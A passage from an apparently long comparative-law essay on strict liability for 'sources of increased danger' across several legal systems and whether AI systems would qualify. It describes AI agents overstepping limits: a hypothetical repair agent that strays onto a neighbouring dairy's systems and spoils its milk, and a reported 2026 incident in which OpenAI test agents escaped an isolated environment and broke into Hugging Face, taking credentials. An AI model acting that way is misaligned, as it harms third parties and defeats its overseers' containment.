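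An injured victim can recover lost earnings, treatment costs and moral damage from the possessor without proving fault. The family of a person killed can claim for their own suffering. In April 2018 Ukraine's Supreme Court extended this to a boy born after his father's death, reasoning that otherwise he would be worse off than children already born. Ukrainian courts normally award a single sum for moral damage, but can order regular payments after an injury.

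The man whose car burned when the car next to it caught fire also claimed for stress and disruption to his family's life. According to Krat, the Supreme Court decided this part of the claim under the ordinary fault rule rather than strict liability, because nobody had been hurt. The company had not disproved its fault, so it still had to pay 10,000 hryvnias. (Krat dates the decision to 5 December 2022, not August 2023. The earlier date is probably correct, because a later ruling also uses it.) Russian law is more restrictive, and generally allows compensation for moral damage from violations of property rights only where a statute provides for it.

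Purely financial loss is loss that does not follow from an injury or from damage to the claimant's property. If a burning lorry closes a street for a week, the owner of a singed shopfront can claim for repairs and lost sales. A café further along has also lost customers, but the fire did not damage its property. Article 22 ties lost income to the violation of a right, and it is hard to name a right of the café that the fire violated. The driver of the borrowed car, whose case SUD.UA reported, could claim without owning the car because he lawfully held it, but the café has no right in the street.

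Lost data falls somewhere between the two. If a power surge destroys a server, the cost of recovering the files can count as an expense of restoring the owner's rights. The position is less clear if the files are lost but the server is undamaged. A 2023 amendment to the Ukrainian code helps claimants here by recognising "digital things", which exist only in a digital environment and have property value, and extending the rules on things to them. Russia removed information from its code's list of objects of civil rights in 2008, so a claimant there would do better to frame the loss as the cost of restoring the data. Leaked personal data is harder to fit into either category, since the owner still has the data and may have lost no money.

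Neither code sets a general ceiling on compensation, although special statutes set one for some activities. Insurance only divides the compensation between the insurer and the insured. Ukraine's Supreme Court held in June 2018 that the two are not jointly liable for damage to property in a road accident, so the victim cannot demand the whole sum from either. One large accident can therefore cost a company more than it owns.

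## How do other civil codes treat dangerous activities?

Many legal systems make it easier to claim compensation for harm caused by dangerous activities, but they differ on two points that matter for a new technology. Some let judges decide which activities count as dangerous, while others leave this to the legislature. Some excuse a defendant who proves they took enough care, but Ukrainian and Russian law does not.

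### Codes that kept the Soviet clause

Article 948 of the Belarusian code is almost a copy of Russia's Article 1079, with the same open list and the same defences. Article 931 in Kazakhstan and Article 999 in Uzbekistan have the same structure but an older list, which names kinds of operators, such as transport organisations, industrial enterprises and car owners, instead of machines and substances. Lahe (2010), in *Regulation of Strict Liability in the CFR*, gives nearly the same list from the Estonian Soviet code of 1964. The difference between the older and newer lists has little effect on ordinary cases because both are open. A claimant suing an AI company might find the older list slightly easier to use, since the claimant could compare the company with an industrial enterprise instead of comparing a program with a strong poison.

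Kazakhstan also has a law on AI, which EY (2025) reported would take effect on 18 January 2026. Article 8 of the Republic of Kazakhstan's *On Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes everyone who helps create or operate an AI system responsible for it according to their role. The law creates no separate claim for victims. According to AIPPI's *Kazakhstan Adopts its First AI Law*, the civil code governs liability for harm, so a victim would have to claim under either the ordinary fault rule or Article 931.

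The AI law could still affect that choice. Article 17 sorts systems by risk and by autonomy. A high-risk system is one whose failure could cause an emergency or endanger lives, and a highly autonomous one makes decisions that people cannot correct or cancel. The definition of high autonomy is close to the Soviet test of incomplete control, so a claimant could use a high-autonomy classification as evidence that a system is a source of increased danger. Owners and possessors classify the risk of their own systems, which gives them a reason to choose a lower category. A defendant could point to Article 11, which requires systems to be safe enough to exclude unforeseen consequences, and argue that a compliant system is under control. Some Kazakh scholars want to settle the matter by adding an article to the civil code.

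### Lithuania and Latvia

Article 6.270 of the Lithuanian code and Article 2347 of the Latvian code also have open lists, but they give the possessor an extra defence, which is to prove that the victim's gross negligence caused the harm. Karklins quotes the Latvian text in *Third-Party's Fault as an Exclusion from Strict Liability*. The drunk man who lay down on an unlit road would recover part of his lost earnings and all his treatment costs in Russia, but he might get nothing in Latvia or Lithuania.

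In 2014, Lithuania's Supreme Court set two conditions for a source of increased danger. The risk of harm must be extremely high, and precautions must be unable to eliminate it. The second condition resembles the Russian test, but the first adds a threshold missing from the Russian definition. Mačerauskaitė (2025), in *Dirbtinio intelekto technologijos atsakomybės reguliavimas*, a Vilnius master's thesis on AI liability, concludes that courts would have to apply these conditions to each AI system separately. The risk categories in the European Union's AI Act offer some guidance, but they mostly reflect a system's field of use, such as education or policing, rather than how much damage it could do.

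Latvia's parliament added four examples to its clause in 2012: transport, "undertakings", construction and dangerous substances. Rasnacs, in *Possible Improvement of Provisions of Latvian Civil Law Concerning Liability for Damages*, objects that "undertakings" could mean any business. Rasnacs would limit strict liability to an activity's typical risks and exclude activities that are "a matter of common usage", meaning that a large fraction of people do them. This exclusion comes from the Principles of European Tort Law, a model text written by academics. It would exempt ordinary driving, although Latvia's Supreme Court applied the clause to a delivery van in 2013.

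The American scholar Steven Shavell argues instead that strict liability should also cover common dangerous activities. Rasnacs replies that licensing and other preventive rules do more for safety than liability does, and that a broad rule would expose too many people to claims. This is a reasonable argument against relying on liability alone, but it doesn't explain why victims should lose their protection once a dangerous activity becomes common.

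Latvian lawyers also disagree about harm that a third person causes. Suppose someone pushes a pedestrian in front of a moving car. Jūlijs Gilmanis argued in 1979 that the driver was liable, since none of the listed defences applied. Karklins would release the driver, which gives possessors a defence that does not appear in the code. Karklins reasons that legislators did not introduce strict liability for cars to deal with people pushing each other into the road. But Karklins would hold the driver liable if a fly hit the driver's eye and the car crashed, because momentary loss of control is a normal risk of driving.

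When someone hires a machine, Latvian courts look at who directs its work. In a 2020 case about a tower crane that caused damage on a building site, the Supreme Court accepted that the crane's owner could count as its possessor, but stressed that the lessee actually controlled the crane's work and could give its operator binding instructions. Rasnacs concludes that the person in control should be liable. In the Russian case of the hired loader, by contrast, the starting point was that a machine leased with its crew stays in the lessor's possession.

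### Estonia's test of expert care

Estonia replaced its Soviet clause in 2002. Section 1056 of its Law of Obligations Act (Riigi Teataja) makes the person who manages a "major source of danger" liable regardless of fault. A thing or activity qualifies if it may cause major or frequent damage even when a specialist handles it with due diligence. This is more precise than the Soviet test because a judge has to decide only how much harm would remain with a competent expert in charge, not how much control is enough. The definition also covers anything similar to a source for which another law already imposes strict liability.

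Estonian courts have used the section cautiously. They refused to apply similar rules to a car-park barrier that fell on someone's head, a telephone pole that a car hit, and a burst water pipe that ruined a neighbour's wallpaper. In 2007 the Supreme Court also rejected a claim about a roller conveyor whose moving chain could catch a worker's hand. The worker could have kept a safe distance, or switched the machine off before pulling a splinter from between the rollers. Lahe supports the general clause because it can adapt to new technology without being amended, but warns that it will matter little if courts rarely apply it.

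In Estonia, strict liability can apply between the possessors of two sources of danger. In another 2007 case, about an accident involving a car and an animal, the Supreme Court held that the animal's keeper could be strictly liable to the car's possessor. The danger from the car could only reduce the compensation. In Ukraine or Russia, such a claim between two possessors would depend on fault.

Section 1056 lists no defences. Lahe thinks force majeure would be a defence only if it was so decisive that the harm no longer came from the source's own danger. The section covers death, injury and damage to things, so someone who has lost only money needs another basis for a claim.

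The owner of a dangerous structure or substance is liable for the damage it causes even if the owner was careful, but care affects what the victim must prove. Under section 1058, if a chemical tank could have caused the damage, the court presumes that it did. The presumption does not apply if the owner operated the tank according to the rules and without disturbance. A careful owner who keeps good records can therefore make the victim prove causation.

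### Poland's enterprises run by natural forces

Article 435 of the Polish code covers enterprises "set in motion by natural forces", such as steam, gas, electricity or liquid fuels. Whoever runs the enterprise on their own account is liable for harm from its operation. The defences are force majeure and harm that was entirely the fault of the victim or of a third person for whom the enterprise is not responsible.

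The wording suits the age of steam, but almost every business now uses electricity, so Polish courts ask whether the enterprise as a whole depends on converting natural forces into work. This test covers a steelworks but not an office full of computers. A large data centre would be harder to classify. It may use as much power as a town, but harm from an AI model running there would usually come from the model's output and have little to do with the electricity.

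Kubera's *Odpowiedzialność za szkody wynikające z działania systemów sztucznej inteligencji* describes two routes to compensation for people harmed by AI in the European Union: strict liability for defective products and national rules based on fault. A claim under Article 435 would be a third route, and probably a difficult one.

### Italy and Portugal: presumed fault

The Italian and Portuguese civil codes presume that a person who carries on a dangerous activity is at fault for the harm it causes. This is milder than strict liability, although Lahe counts both countries among those with a general clause on strict liability. Article 2050 of the Italian code applies to any activity that is dangerous by its nature or because of the means used. The person carrying it on must pay for the harm unless they prove that they took every suitable measure to prevent it. Article 493(2) of the Portuguese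 code is very similar and refers to all the measures that the circumstances required.

The defence is harder to prove than the one under the ordinary fault rule in Ukraine or Russia. An Italian firm cannot succeed just by showing that it broke no regulation, because courts expect it to have used the precautions that current technology made available. Defendants often fail, so some Italian lawyers think the article imposes strict liability in practice.

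Neither clause requires a physical source of danger. From 2003 to 2018, Italy's privacy code applied Article 2050 to anyone who caused harm by processing personal data. That is a clear precedent for treating a use of software like a dangerous activity, although establishing it took a statute.

Both countries have separate rules for cars. Under Article 2054 of the Italian code, a driver can usually escape liability by proving they did everything possible to avoid the damage, but not if the cause was a defect in the car's construction or maintenance. The driver whose corroded brake line burst would therefore have to pay in Italy too.

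Courts can create a presumption of fault even without such an article. No Finnish statute expressly required defendants to disprove fault in cases of special danger, but Mačerauskaitė reports that Finnish courts have made them do so, for example after a sudden release of sulphurous soot from a power plant or a leak from an underground petrol tank.

### What the Italian defence changes for a firm

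Suppose a fireworks factory can choose between four levels of precaution. The figures are invented and show thousands of euros a year.

| Precautions | Cost of precautions | Expected harm to others | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Sprinklers | 20 | 50 | 70 |
| Sprinklers and separate storage | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Every suitable measure | 55 | 10 | 65 |

Under strict liability the factory pays for both the precautions and the harm, so it minimizes their total cost. It spends 40 on sprinklers and separate storage and expects to pay 20 in damages. The remaining measures are not worth buying because they would cost another 15 and prevent only 10 of harm.

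Under the Italian rule, a factory that proves it took every suitable measure pays no damages, so its only cost is the 55 it spends on those measures. If it takes less care, it must also pay for the harm, which brings its total cost to at least 60. It therefore takes every measure. It spends 15 more on safety than it would under strict liability, but this prevents only 10 more of harm, and its victims bear the remaining 10 themselves.

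The extra spending depends on the cost of meeting the standard. If every suitable measure cost 70 instead of 55, the factory would be better off installing sprinklers and separate storage and paying damages when accidents happened, so the defence would not change its spending on safety. In general, a firm tries to qualify for the defence only if full compliance costs less than the lowest total cost it could achieve under strict liability.

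The effect of the defence also depends on how likely the court is to accept the firm's evidence. A judge hears the case after an explosion, when it is easy to think of one more measure that would have helped. If the defence succeeds only some of the time, taking every measure costs the firm 55 plus the damages in the cases it loses. In this example, the total falls below 60 only if the defence succeeds more than half the time. A court that almost never accepts the defence therefore gives the firm the same incentives as strict liability.

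A more lenient court might require only the precautions that are worth their cost. Brants recommends this approach for ordinary fault liability in Latvia in *Piesardzības pasākumu nozīme*, arguing that courts there push people to spend too much on precautions. The factory in our example would then spend 40 on precautions, as it would under strict liability, but its victims, rather than the factory, would bear the remaining 20 of harm.

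The Italian defence also affects what kind of care a firm pays for. Inspection records, certificates and recognised equipment are easy to show to a judge. Making fewer fireworks also reduces harm, but it does not help the firm prove that it took every suitable measure while making the rest. A firm that already meets the standard gains little from inventing a better precaution, since its victims already bear the remaining losses. Courts might even expect the firm to use the new precaution in the next case.

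### Lists and special statutes

German law has no general clause for dangerous activities. The drafters of its civil code, in force since 1900, treated fault as the normal basis of liability, and the legislature imposes strict liability for particular dangers through separate statutes. Lahe traces this approach to the Prussian Railway Act of 1838. Rules for cars followed in 1909 and for aircraft in 1922, and later statutes cover other dangers, including nuclear plants, pipelines, genetic engineering and environmentally hazardous installations.

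German courts do not extend these statutes to new dangers by analogy. This makes the law predictable and lets insurers see which activities need cover. But victims of a new technology have to rely on fault or product liability until the legislature acts. The law of 1909 came more than twenty years after the first petrol-driven cars.

Many of the statutes also cap compensation. Section 12 of the Road Traffic Act limits a car keeper's strict liability for deaths and injuries to 5 million euros per accident, or 10 million if an automated driving function caused it. A victim who can prove fault may claim more. The higher limit shows how a list system can respond to AI, since the legislature changed the rule for one machine that uses AI without changing it for other AI systems.

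The Dutch code lists sources of danger together in Articles 6:173 to 6:177, which cover dangerous equipment, buildings, dangerous substances, waste dumps and mining. Rasnacs recommends the mining article as a model for Latvia because it also lists the typical risks for which the operator must pay.

China's civil code combines a general clause with a list of specific activities. Article 1236 makes anyone who engages in highly dangerous operations liable for the harm they cause. The following articles cover nuclear facilities, aircraft, dangerous substances, work at height, high voltage, underground excavation and high-speed rail. Each specifies who is liable and what defences are available. The defences for nuclear facilities are war and similar events or the victim's intent, while the possessor of explosives can also rely on force majeure.

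Lawyers disagree about whether Article 1236 of China's Civil Code can support a claim over something the later articles do not mention. If it can, China has an open clause much like Ukraine's. If it only introduces the activities listed in those articles, victims of a new technology are in much the same position as in Germany.

Under two of the Chinese provisions, taking care can limit liability, though it is not a general defence. Under Article 1242, if someone unlawfully takes possession of a highly dangerous object, the owner is jointly liable unless the owner proves that they took a high degree of care to prevent the taking. Under Article 1244, a statutory cap on compensation does not protect someone who acted intentionally or with gross negligence.

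### The common-law rule

English and American courts developed their own rule from *Rylands v. Fletcher*, an English case of the 1860s in which water escaped from a reservoir and flooded a neighbour's mine. American courts often follow the Restatements, summaries of the law written by the American Law Institute, a private body. The Restatement (Second) of Torts lists six factors that help decide whether an activity is "abnormally dangerous": a high degree of risk, the likelihood that any harm will be great, the inability to eliminate the risk with reasonable care, how uncommon the activity is, whether it suits the place, and whether its dangers outweigh its value to the community. Rasnacs mentions a service station that was strictly liable because it had put its underground petrol tanks close to residential water wells. The Restatement (Third) requires only that the activity create a foreseeable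 and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care, and that it not be in common usage. Driving therefore falls outside the American rule, although it is the standard case of strict liability in Ukraine and Russia.

| Legal system | Open clause or list | Who is liable | Is proof of care a defence? | Could software fall within the words? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belarus, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan | Open clause with examples | The possessor | No | Possibly |
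| Lithuania | Open clause with examples | The possessor | No | Possibly, if the risk is extremely high |
| Latvia | Open clause with examples | The possessor | No | Possibly; "undertakings" is very broad |
| Estonia | Open clause with a definition, plus special rules | The person who manages the source; for some sources, the owner or direct possessor | No, but it can affect proof of causation | Possibly, if serious harm remains despite expert care |
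| Poland | Clause for one type of enterprise | Whoever runs the enterprise | No | Probably not by itself |
| Italy, Portugal | Open clause | Whoever carries on the activity | Yes, if they took every suitable or required measure | Yes, if its use is a dangerous activity |
| Germany | Special statutes | Usually the keeper or operator | Generally no | Only as part of something a statute covers, such as a car |
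| China | General clause followed by a list | The operator, possessor or user, depending on the danger | No, but gross negligence can remove a cap | Unsettled |
| United States (Restatements) | General test | Whoever carries on the activity | No | Possibly, if it is not in common usage |

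## Would a court treat advanced AI as a source of increased danger?

A Ukrainian or Russian court would almost certainly treat a self-driving car as a source of increased danger, and would probably not treat an ordinary chatbot as one. It is less clear how a court would classify an AI agent that acts on other people's computers. Neither Article 1187 of the Ukrainian code nor Article 1079 of the Russian code mentions AI, so a judge would have to reason from earlier decisions about things those articles don't list.

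### Scooters, cows and a basketball stand

Ukraine's Supreme Court explained its method for identifying sources of increased danger most fully in a case where a child on an electric scooter collided with a lorry (No. 127/5920/22, decided on 15 March 2023). The special rule for collisions applied only if the scooter, like the lorry, was a source of increased danger, and the code does not mention scooters.

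The court began with a general test, which Pohribnyi quotes. The activity must involve material objects or natural (physical) processes whose qualities and quantities, at a given time and place, create a greater danger of harm than people meet in ordinary life. The danger can exist while someone merely possesses the object and nobody is operating it.

The court then treated riding a scooter, monowheel or Segway in traffic as a source of increased danger if its electric motor was driving it at the time, regardless of the motor's power. Someone pushing the same scooter along with one foot would presumably fall under the ordinary fault rule. This test is crude, since a slow motor-driven scooter counts and a fast bicycle presumably does not, but a judge can apply it without measuring anyone's speed.

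Civil liability also does not depend on whether the scooter's motor is strong enough to make it a "mechanical vehicle", or on whether the scooter is a vehicle under traffic law. Courts do have to answer the traffic-law question when they deal with drunk riders. According to the Ukrainian bar association's digest, a court in the Odesa region decided in April 2026 that a scooter was a vehicle, relying on a 2023 statute about electric vehicles. By the same logic, a regulator's label for an AI system might be useful evidence, but it would not decide whether Article 1187 applies.

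In the cow case, by contrast, the Joint Chamber of the Supreme Court's civil court found on 20 June 2018 no basis for the owner's liability under either the special rule or the fault rule. A cow on a road can kill a driver, and nobody fully controls where a cow walks, so the Soviet test of incomplete control would seem to cover it. The reasons Pohribnyi quotes are mostly about the owner's lack of fault and do not explain why a cow is not a source of increased danger. The most likely explanation is that legislators listed wild animals, service dogs and fighting dogs, which suggests that they did not mean to include ordinary farm animals.

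In the case of the collapsed basketball stand, the court asked how much risk would remain if people used the stand as intended and followed all the technical requirements. The lower courts had not found that it would be comparably dangerous under those conditions. If it had been, the court reasoned, the law on sport would not have allowed anyone to use it for basketball.

The decision about the parked car that caught fire adds the idea of a "mixed" source, an object that can be dangerous in several ways at once. A car, for example, is dangerous because of its motion, its fuel and its electrical system. It does not matter whether the possessor was using the object for its normal purpose, as long as one of its harmful properties caused the damage. Russia's Supreme Court took a narrower view in the case of the broken-down car.

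Taken together, the Ukrainian decisions give a judge four questions to ask about an AI system:

- Does the activity involve a physical object or process that makes harm more likely than in ordinary life?
- Would a serious risk remain if everyone used the system properly and followed the technical rules?
- Is the dangerous activity a regular one, or did someone make a single odd use of something harmless?
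- Did the harm come from the property that makes the system dangerous?

A Russian judge could give less weight to whether a physical object is involved, because the 2010 definition covers "any activity" that people cannot fully control and deals with dangerous objects and substances separately.

### A self-driving car

Vehicles are on both lists, and a car driven by software is as heavy and fast as one driven by a person. If the software mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow and the car breaks the pedestrian's leg, the car's weight and speed still cause the injury, so the victim would not have to prove anything about the software.

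Osman Izhaev and Dmitriy Kuteynikov reach the same conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence Systems and Non-Contractual Civil Liability* (2024), and add drones and surgical robots. Buletsa excluded surgery from the sources of increased danger because the surgeon controls the instruments. That reason doesn't apply if a robot chooses where to cut, so automating an activity could bring it under strict liability.

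A ruling on a self-driving car would not settle much about other AI. The court would be classifying the car, and could do so without considering whether software can be dangerous by itself.

### A chatbot

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how much of a painkiller he can safely take with alcohol. The answer is wrong, and he ends up in hospital.

Some of the tests favour him. The company runs the chatbot all day, so the activity is regular. No developer can prevent every wrong answer, so some risk remains however careful the company is.

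The comparison with ordinary life is harder for him. People also get bad medical advice from websites, magazines and relatives, and courts do not treat any of these as similar to explosives. The large amount of electricity the chatbot's servers use does not help him either, because it played no more part in the poisoning than a car's fuel plays when a passenger opens a door into a passer-by. The man also read the answer and decided to act on it. This may not break the chain of causation, but it makes the chatbot look more like a careless adviser than a dangerous machine.

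A court would therefore probably apply the ordinary fault rule. The man would still have an advantage, because under both codes the defendant has to disprove fault. But a company that had tested its model well and warned users about medical questions might be able to do so.

Classification would depend on what the model was doing, so the result could change if a hospital connected the same model to a pump that delivers painkillers into patients' veins. Strong drugs can already count as a source of increased danger, and no one would be reading the model's output to notice a mistake.

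### An agent on other people's computers

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task in many steps without asking a person to approve each one. Suppose a software company sends an agent to repair a fault on a customer's server. The agent follows a network connection into the systems of a dairy next door, misreads a setting and switches off the refrigeration, spoiling forty tonnes of milk. The dairy has no contract with the software company.

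This is much closer to a traditional accident than the chatbot's bad advice is, because nobody at the dairy decided to trust the agent and the damage is physical. The agent chose its own steps, so the software company had only partial control over them.

The company would have two good arguments. First, human technicians and ordinary programs also switch off the wrong machine, so the danger may be no greater than in ordinary business life. Second, if the company could have prevented the accident by limiting the agent's access, the danger was within reasonable human control, like that of the basketball stand. The dairy would then need to rely on fault, and it might well be able to, because the company would have to explain why it had not limited the agent's access.

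The dairy could reply that one missing precaution does not decide the matter. Better brakes would prevent many car accidents, but cars are still sources of increased danger because careful drivers with good brakes still have accidents. The court should ask how often such agents exceed their instructions when all the usual safeguards are in place. Test results on this point would probably matter more than any argument about the nature of software. They might also put developers in an awkward position, because a company that carefully measures the remaining risk produces evidence for its own strict liability.

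The rule about untypical use is hard to apply to agents because many of them run on general-purpose models, which have no single intended use. Izhaev and Kuteynikov note that even developers struggle to foresee everything such models might do. If a customer tricks an accounting agent into attacking a bank, a court could treat the attack as a single odd use of a harmless program, or as an example of what makes the underlying model dangerous.

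A Ukrainian court could accept the dairy's claim by focusing on the refrigeration equipment and the computers that control it. A Russian court could accept it more easily, because running the agent could itself count as the activity that people cannot fully control. The claim would be uncertain in either country.

### What legal scholars propose

Scholars have mostly argued by analogy. The articles on AI by Izhaev and Kuteynikov, Michurin, Zhornokui and Kazantsev cite no court ruling that applies Article 1187 or Article 1079 to an AI system.

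Yurii Zhornokui takes the broadest view in *Artificial Intelligence: Issues of Liability at the Current Stage of Doctrine's Development* (2024). Zhornokui argues that AI is property, not a person, so someone else must be liable for the harm it causes, and that existing law already has a category for property that can cause harm without its owner's fault. Zhornokui would therefore treat AI as a source of increased danger under Article 1187 and apply the collision rule in Article 1188 when several such sources interact. In Russia, V. A. Laptev also regards AI systems as sources of increased danger.

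Zozuliak, Zelisko and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as an object of civil law regulation*, also see AI as an object, but would apply the rules on dangerous sources alongside consumer, intellectual property and information technology law. They oppose treating AI as a legal person, partly because making a machine legally responsible would not stop it from doing harm.

Zhornokui says that scholars are almost unanimous in applying the rules on sources of increased danger to AI. Yevhen Michurin's survey of Ukrainian opinion, *Суб'єкти цивільно-правової відповідальності за шкоду, завдану з використанням штучного інтелекту* (2025), shows more disagreement. O. O. Posykaliuk, for example, would borrow the rules on animals, applying strict liability to an AI system that resembles a guard dog and the fault rule to one that resembles a cow. The analogy is useful because dogs and cows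 both act on their own. Since autonomy alone does not make an animal a source of increased danger, it should not be enough to make AI one.

M. M. Velykanova wants legislators to create a special tort (a separate ground of civil liability) for harm caused by AI. Velykanova argues that such harm is unpredictable and therefore does not fit the idea of an activity that creates increased danger. Unpredictability alone seems to support the opposite conclusion, since it is one reason people cannot fully control something. The argument is stronger if it is about the kind of harm. The timing of a car crash is unpredictable, but the kind of harm it causes is well known. With a general-purpose AI system, even the kind of harm may be unknown in advance, which makes it difficult for a court to say which dangers the possessor has accepted.

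A special tort would let legislators write defences to suit AI, such as a rule for stolen copies of a model. But victims would have to wait for the statute, as they do in Germany.

Michurin calls the special tort a progressive idea, but also discusses liability under Article 1187 for owners of dangerous things that contain AI. According to Michurin, such an owner would be liable if they had not followed the manufacturer's instructions. This condition is hard to reconcile with Article 1187, which makes possessors liable even when they have followed every instruction.

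Izhaev and Kuteynikov would replace the doctrine with a scale of risk. Strict liability would apply to systems that pose an unacceptable or high risk to people's rights and freedoms, and fault liability to the rest. Their main objection to Article 1079, discussed in the next section, is that it puts the burden on the wrong party. They would classify general-purpose models as low-risk unless someone adapts them for a high-risk product. This is the weakest part of the proposal. They expect low-risk systems to be fairly simple and not very autonomous, so that victims can easily find out who was at fault, but a general-purpose model running as an agent may be complex and quite autonomous.

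Dmitriy Kazantsev also prefers a scale in *Legal Mechanisms for Distributing the Responsibility for the Harm Caused by Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). Kazantsev accepts that AI seems to fit the 2010 definition, but would have courts look for fault first. They would consider the owner, the developer, the user and four other groups in an order that depends on the type of system, and would impose liability without fault only if they could not establish anyone's fault. This could be fairer to companies that had behaved well, but victims would lose much of the benefit of strict liability because they would have to wait while experts examined the conduct of up to seven parties.

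Kazantsev argues more convincingly against the opposite extreme, treating an AI system's decisions as force majeure because nobody can fully explain them. Most drivers have only a vague idea of how their cars work, but the law still holds them responsible. People can influence an AI system, for example by correcting its algorithms, without understanding everything it does.

### Is software too different from physical things?

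The strongest textual objection in Ukraine is that the scooter decision requires an object of the material world, and software is not one. A claimant can answer that software always runs on a machine, and that Article 1187 expressly covers the use of "equipment". But this argument would also make a spreadsheet a source of increased danger. The test requires the dangerous qualities to belong to the physical objects or processes involved, and a server running a dangerous agent is physically no different from one running a spreadsheet.

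A better reply is that the program is one of the machine's qualities. The Supreme Court held that a parked car is dangerous because of its construction, not because it can move. The software that controls a refrigeration plant is as much a part of how the plant works as the wiring. This argument works well when AI controls the equipment that causes the harm, but badly when the AI only produces text.

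The Russian list includes high-voltage electricity and nuclear energy, neither of which is a thing in the ordinary sense. Soviet jurists who saw a source of increased danger as an activity did not require a physical object either. The objection that AI is not a physical object is therefore weaker in Russia, though a Russian judge might still hesitate to extend a list of physical dangers to something purely digital.

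### Most AI is harmless

Izhaev and Kuteynikov point out that AI includes both robot vacuum cleaners and autonomous military drones. Treating all of it as dangerous would make little sense. This is a good objection to Laptev's and Zhornokui's broad rule, but not to applying the doctrine to some AI systems. Some dogs are dangerous, but the law does not therefore treat all animals as dangerous, and under the 2010 definition a court can decide about each AI system separately.

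If courts decide case by case, companies cannot know in advance which rule applies to them, and a company that expects to escape strict liability may not prepare for it. Courts could reduce the uncertainty with a simple rule like the one for scooters, based, for instance, on whether the system was carrying out actions itself when the harm occurred or only making suggestions to a person. Like the scooter rule, this would sometimes give odd results. An agent that reorganises a photo album would count as a source of increased danger, unless the court also required a danger of serious harm.

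### Harm done by information

AI can also ruin a reputation, leak medical records or persuade someone to make a bad investment. Unlike physical injuries, these harms often depend on what other people decide to do with the information, and the loss may be purely financial. These differences matter to the doctrine. Newspapers and banks can cause the same kinds of loss without being sources of increased danger.

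One reply is that the harm can be just as serious. Kazantsev classes systems that could disclose confidential information as high-risk, along with those that threaten life and property. Another reply is to change the law. Zozuliak and colleagues support adding an article on "compensation for information damage" to Ukraine's civil code, which suggests they think the present rules are insufficient. Italy also needed a statute before its courts could treat the processing of personal data like a dangerous activity.

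Even if a court classified an AI system as a source of increased danger, some of these losses would remain outside strict liability. In the car fire case, Ukraine's Supreme Court applied the fault rule to the neighbour's claim for distress because nobody had been injured. A court would probably treat a claim for distress over leaked records the same way. If the agent had destroyed only the dairy's order records, the claim would depend on the law on lost data, which is unsettled. For pure information harms, claimants have better prospects under the fault rule and special statutes on privacy and reputation than under Article 1187.

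### What legislators have done

The most far-reaching text comes from the Commonwealth of Independent States (CIS), a group of former Soviet republics that includes Russia, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Its Interparliamentary Assembly adopted a model law on AI technologies on 18 April 2025. The law is not binding, but national parliaments can copy it. According to Andrei Bogustov's *Trends in the Development of Tort Law* (2026), Article 15 imposes liability without fault for harm from high-risk AI and makes owners, developers and operators jointly liable, and Article 36 provides for compulsory insurance.

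Bogustov argues that the model law in effect equates high-risk AI with sources of increased danger, since both lead to liability without fault. The comparison is reasonable as policy. Bogustov quotes an older explanation of strict liability, that modern machines are not wholly under human control, and thinks it applies fully to AI. But liability without fault does not automatically make AI a source of increased danger in law, because defective products also lead to such liability and are a separate category with separate defences. A country that copied Article 15 would still have to decide whether the defences for sources of increased danger, such as theft, applied to AI.

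The assembly's earlier recommendations, from April 2023, call for an emergency stop, or "red button", on AI products. A developer might argue that a system with such a button is under human control and so is not a source of increased danger under the Soviet test. That argument would be weak for a fast-acting agent, because the button helps only if someone notices the problem in time.

Kazakhstan's AI law, described in the previous section, does not declare any AI system to be a source of increased danger.

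Russia has so far dealt with AI liability mainly through experiments. A law in force since 2021 lets companies test new technology under special rules in fields such as transport, medicine and farming. In December 2023 the government introduced a bill (No. 512628-8) on liability for harm caused by AI in these experiments. Under the bill, each experiment's programme must set conditions for liability insurance, including the minimum sum and the risks covered. This would help ensure that victims get paid, but it would leave open whether Article 1079 applies to AI outside the experiments. In a 2020 policy paper, the government had concluded that the technology did not yet require fundamental changes to liability law.

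Ukraine may replace its 2003 civil code. Parliament's speaker, Ruslan Stefanchuk, and other members registered draft Civil Code No. 15150 on 9 April 2026. Parliament passed it at first reading on 28 April with 254 votes, according to UNN's *No marriage permits at age 14*. UNN lists rules on liability for damage caused by AI among the changes but does not describe them. In a draft opinion on the bill, the parliamentary Committee on Legal Policy (2026) mentions substantial changes to how civil liability is understood and a special right in AI-generated works, but not AI damage or sources of increased danger.

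The draft faces strong opposition, mostly for other reasons. More than 40 civil society groups and media outlets have asked parliament not to adopt it, and a petition against it has more than 29,000 signatures, according to h.ua's *Громадські організації та медіа закликали не ухвалювати новий Цивільний кодекс №15150* (2026). The critics worry about free speech, privacy, equality and property, and would prefer to amend the present code. h.ua also warns that a completely new structure could cast doubt on settled case law, which might include the decisions on scooters and parked cars.

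Mykhailo Khomenko, an adviser to the speaker, told Ukrinform in an interview on 2 November 2026 that there was no task to pass the code in 2026 specifically. Until parliament adopts a new code, a Ukrainian victim of an AI accident has to rely on Article 1187 and the cases that interpret it.

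## Would liability fall on the AI developer or on the user?

Even if a court accepts that an AI agent is a source of increased danger, the victim must still sue its possessor, which in Ukraine and Russia means whoever had a lawful basis for holding the source and actually controlled it. The possessor of a car is usually easy to identify because a car has one driver. The possessor of an AI agent can be harder to identify, because one company may own a model that runs in a second company's data centre and does a job for a third.

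The word "possessor" also fits AI systems poorly, because Russian lawyers use it for physical things. Selivanova and Sarkisian (2025), in *Legal Models of Liability for Harm Caused by AI Systems*, would treat whoever holds the rights to an AI system as its lawful possessor. That could be the developer, a customer who commissioned the system, or a user with a licence. If several companies have a lawful basis for possession at once, liability depends on which of them controls the system, and that depends on how the developer supplies the model.

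### The developer runs its own agents

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. They had escaped from a supposedly isolated environment where OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of an unreleased model. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). According to a later complaint, about 700 agents took part and obtained confidential information, including credentials for Hugging Face's systems. The agents also reportedly compromised a customer of the cloud company Modal Labs (Boero 2026, *Incroyable, Hugging Face n'était pas la seule victime de l'agent IA d'OpenAI*).

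Hugging Face decided not to sue. Its chief executive instead asked OpenAI for complete records of the agents' activity and $100 million worth of computing power. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July, according to *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026).

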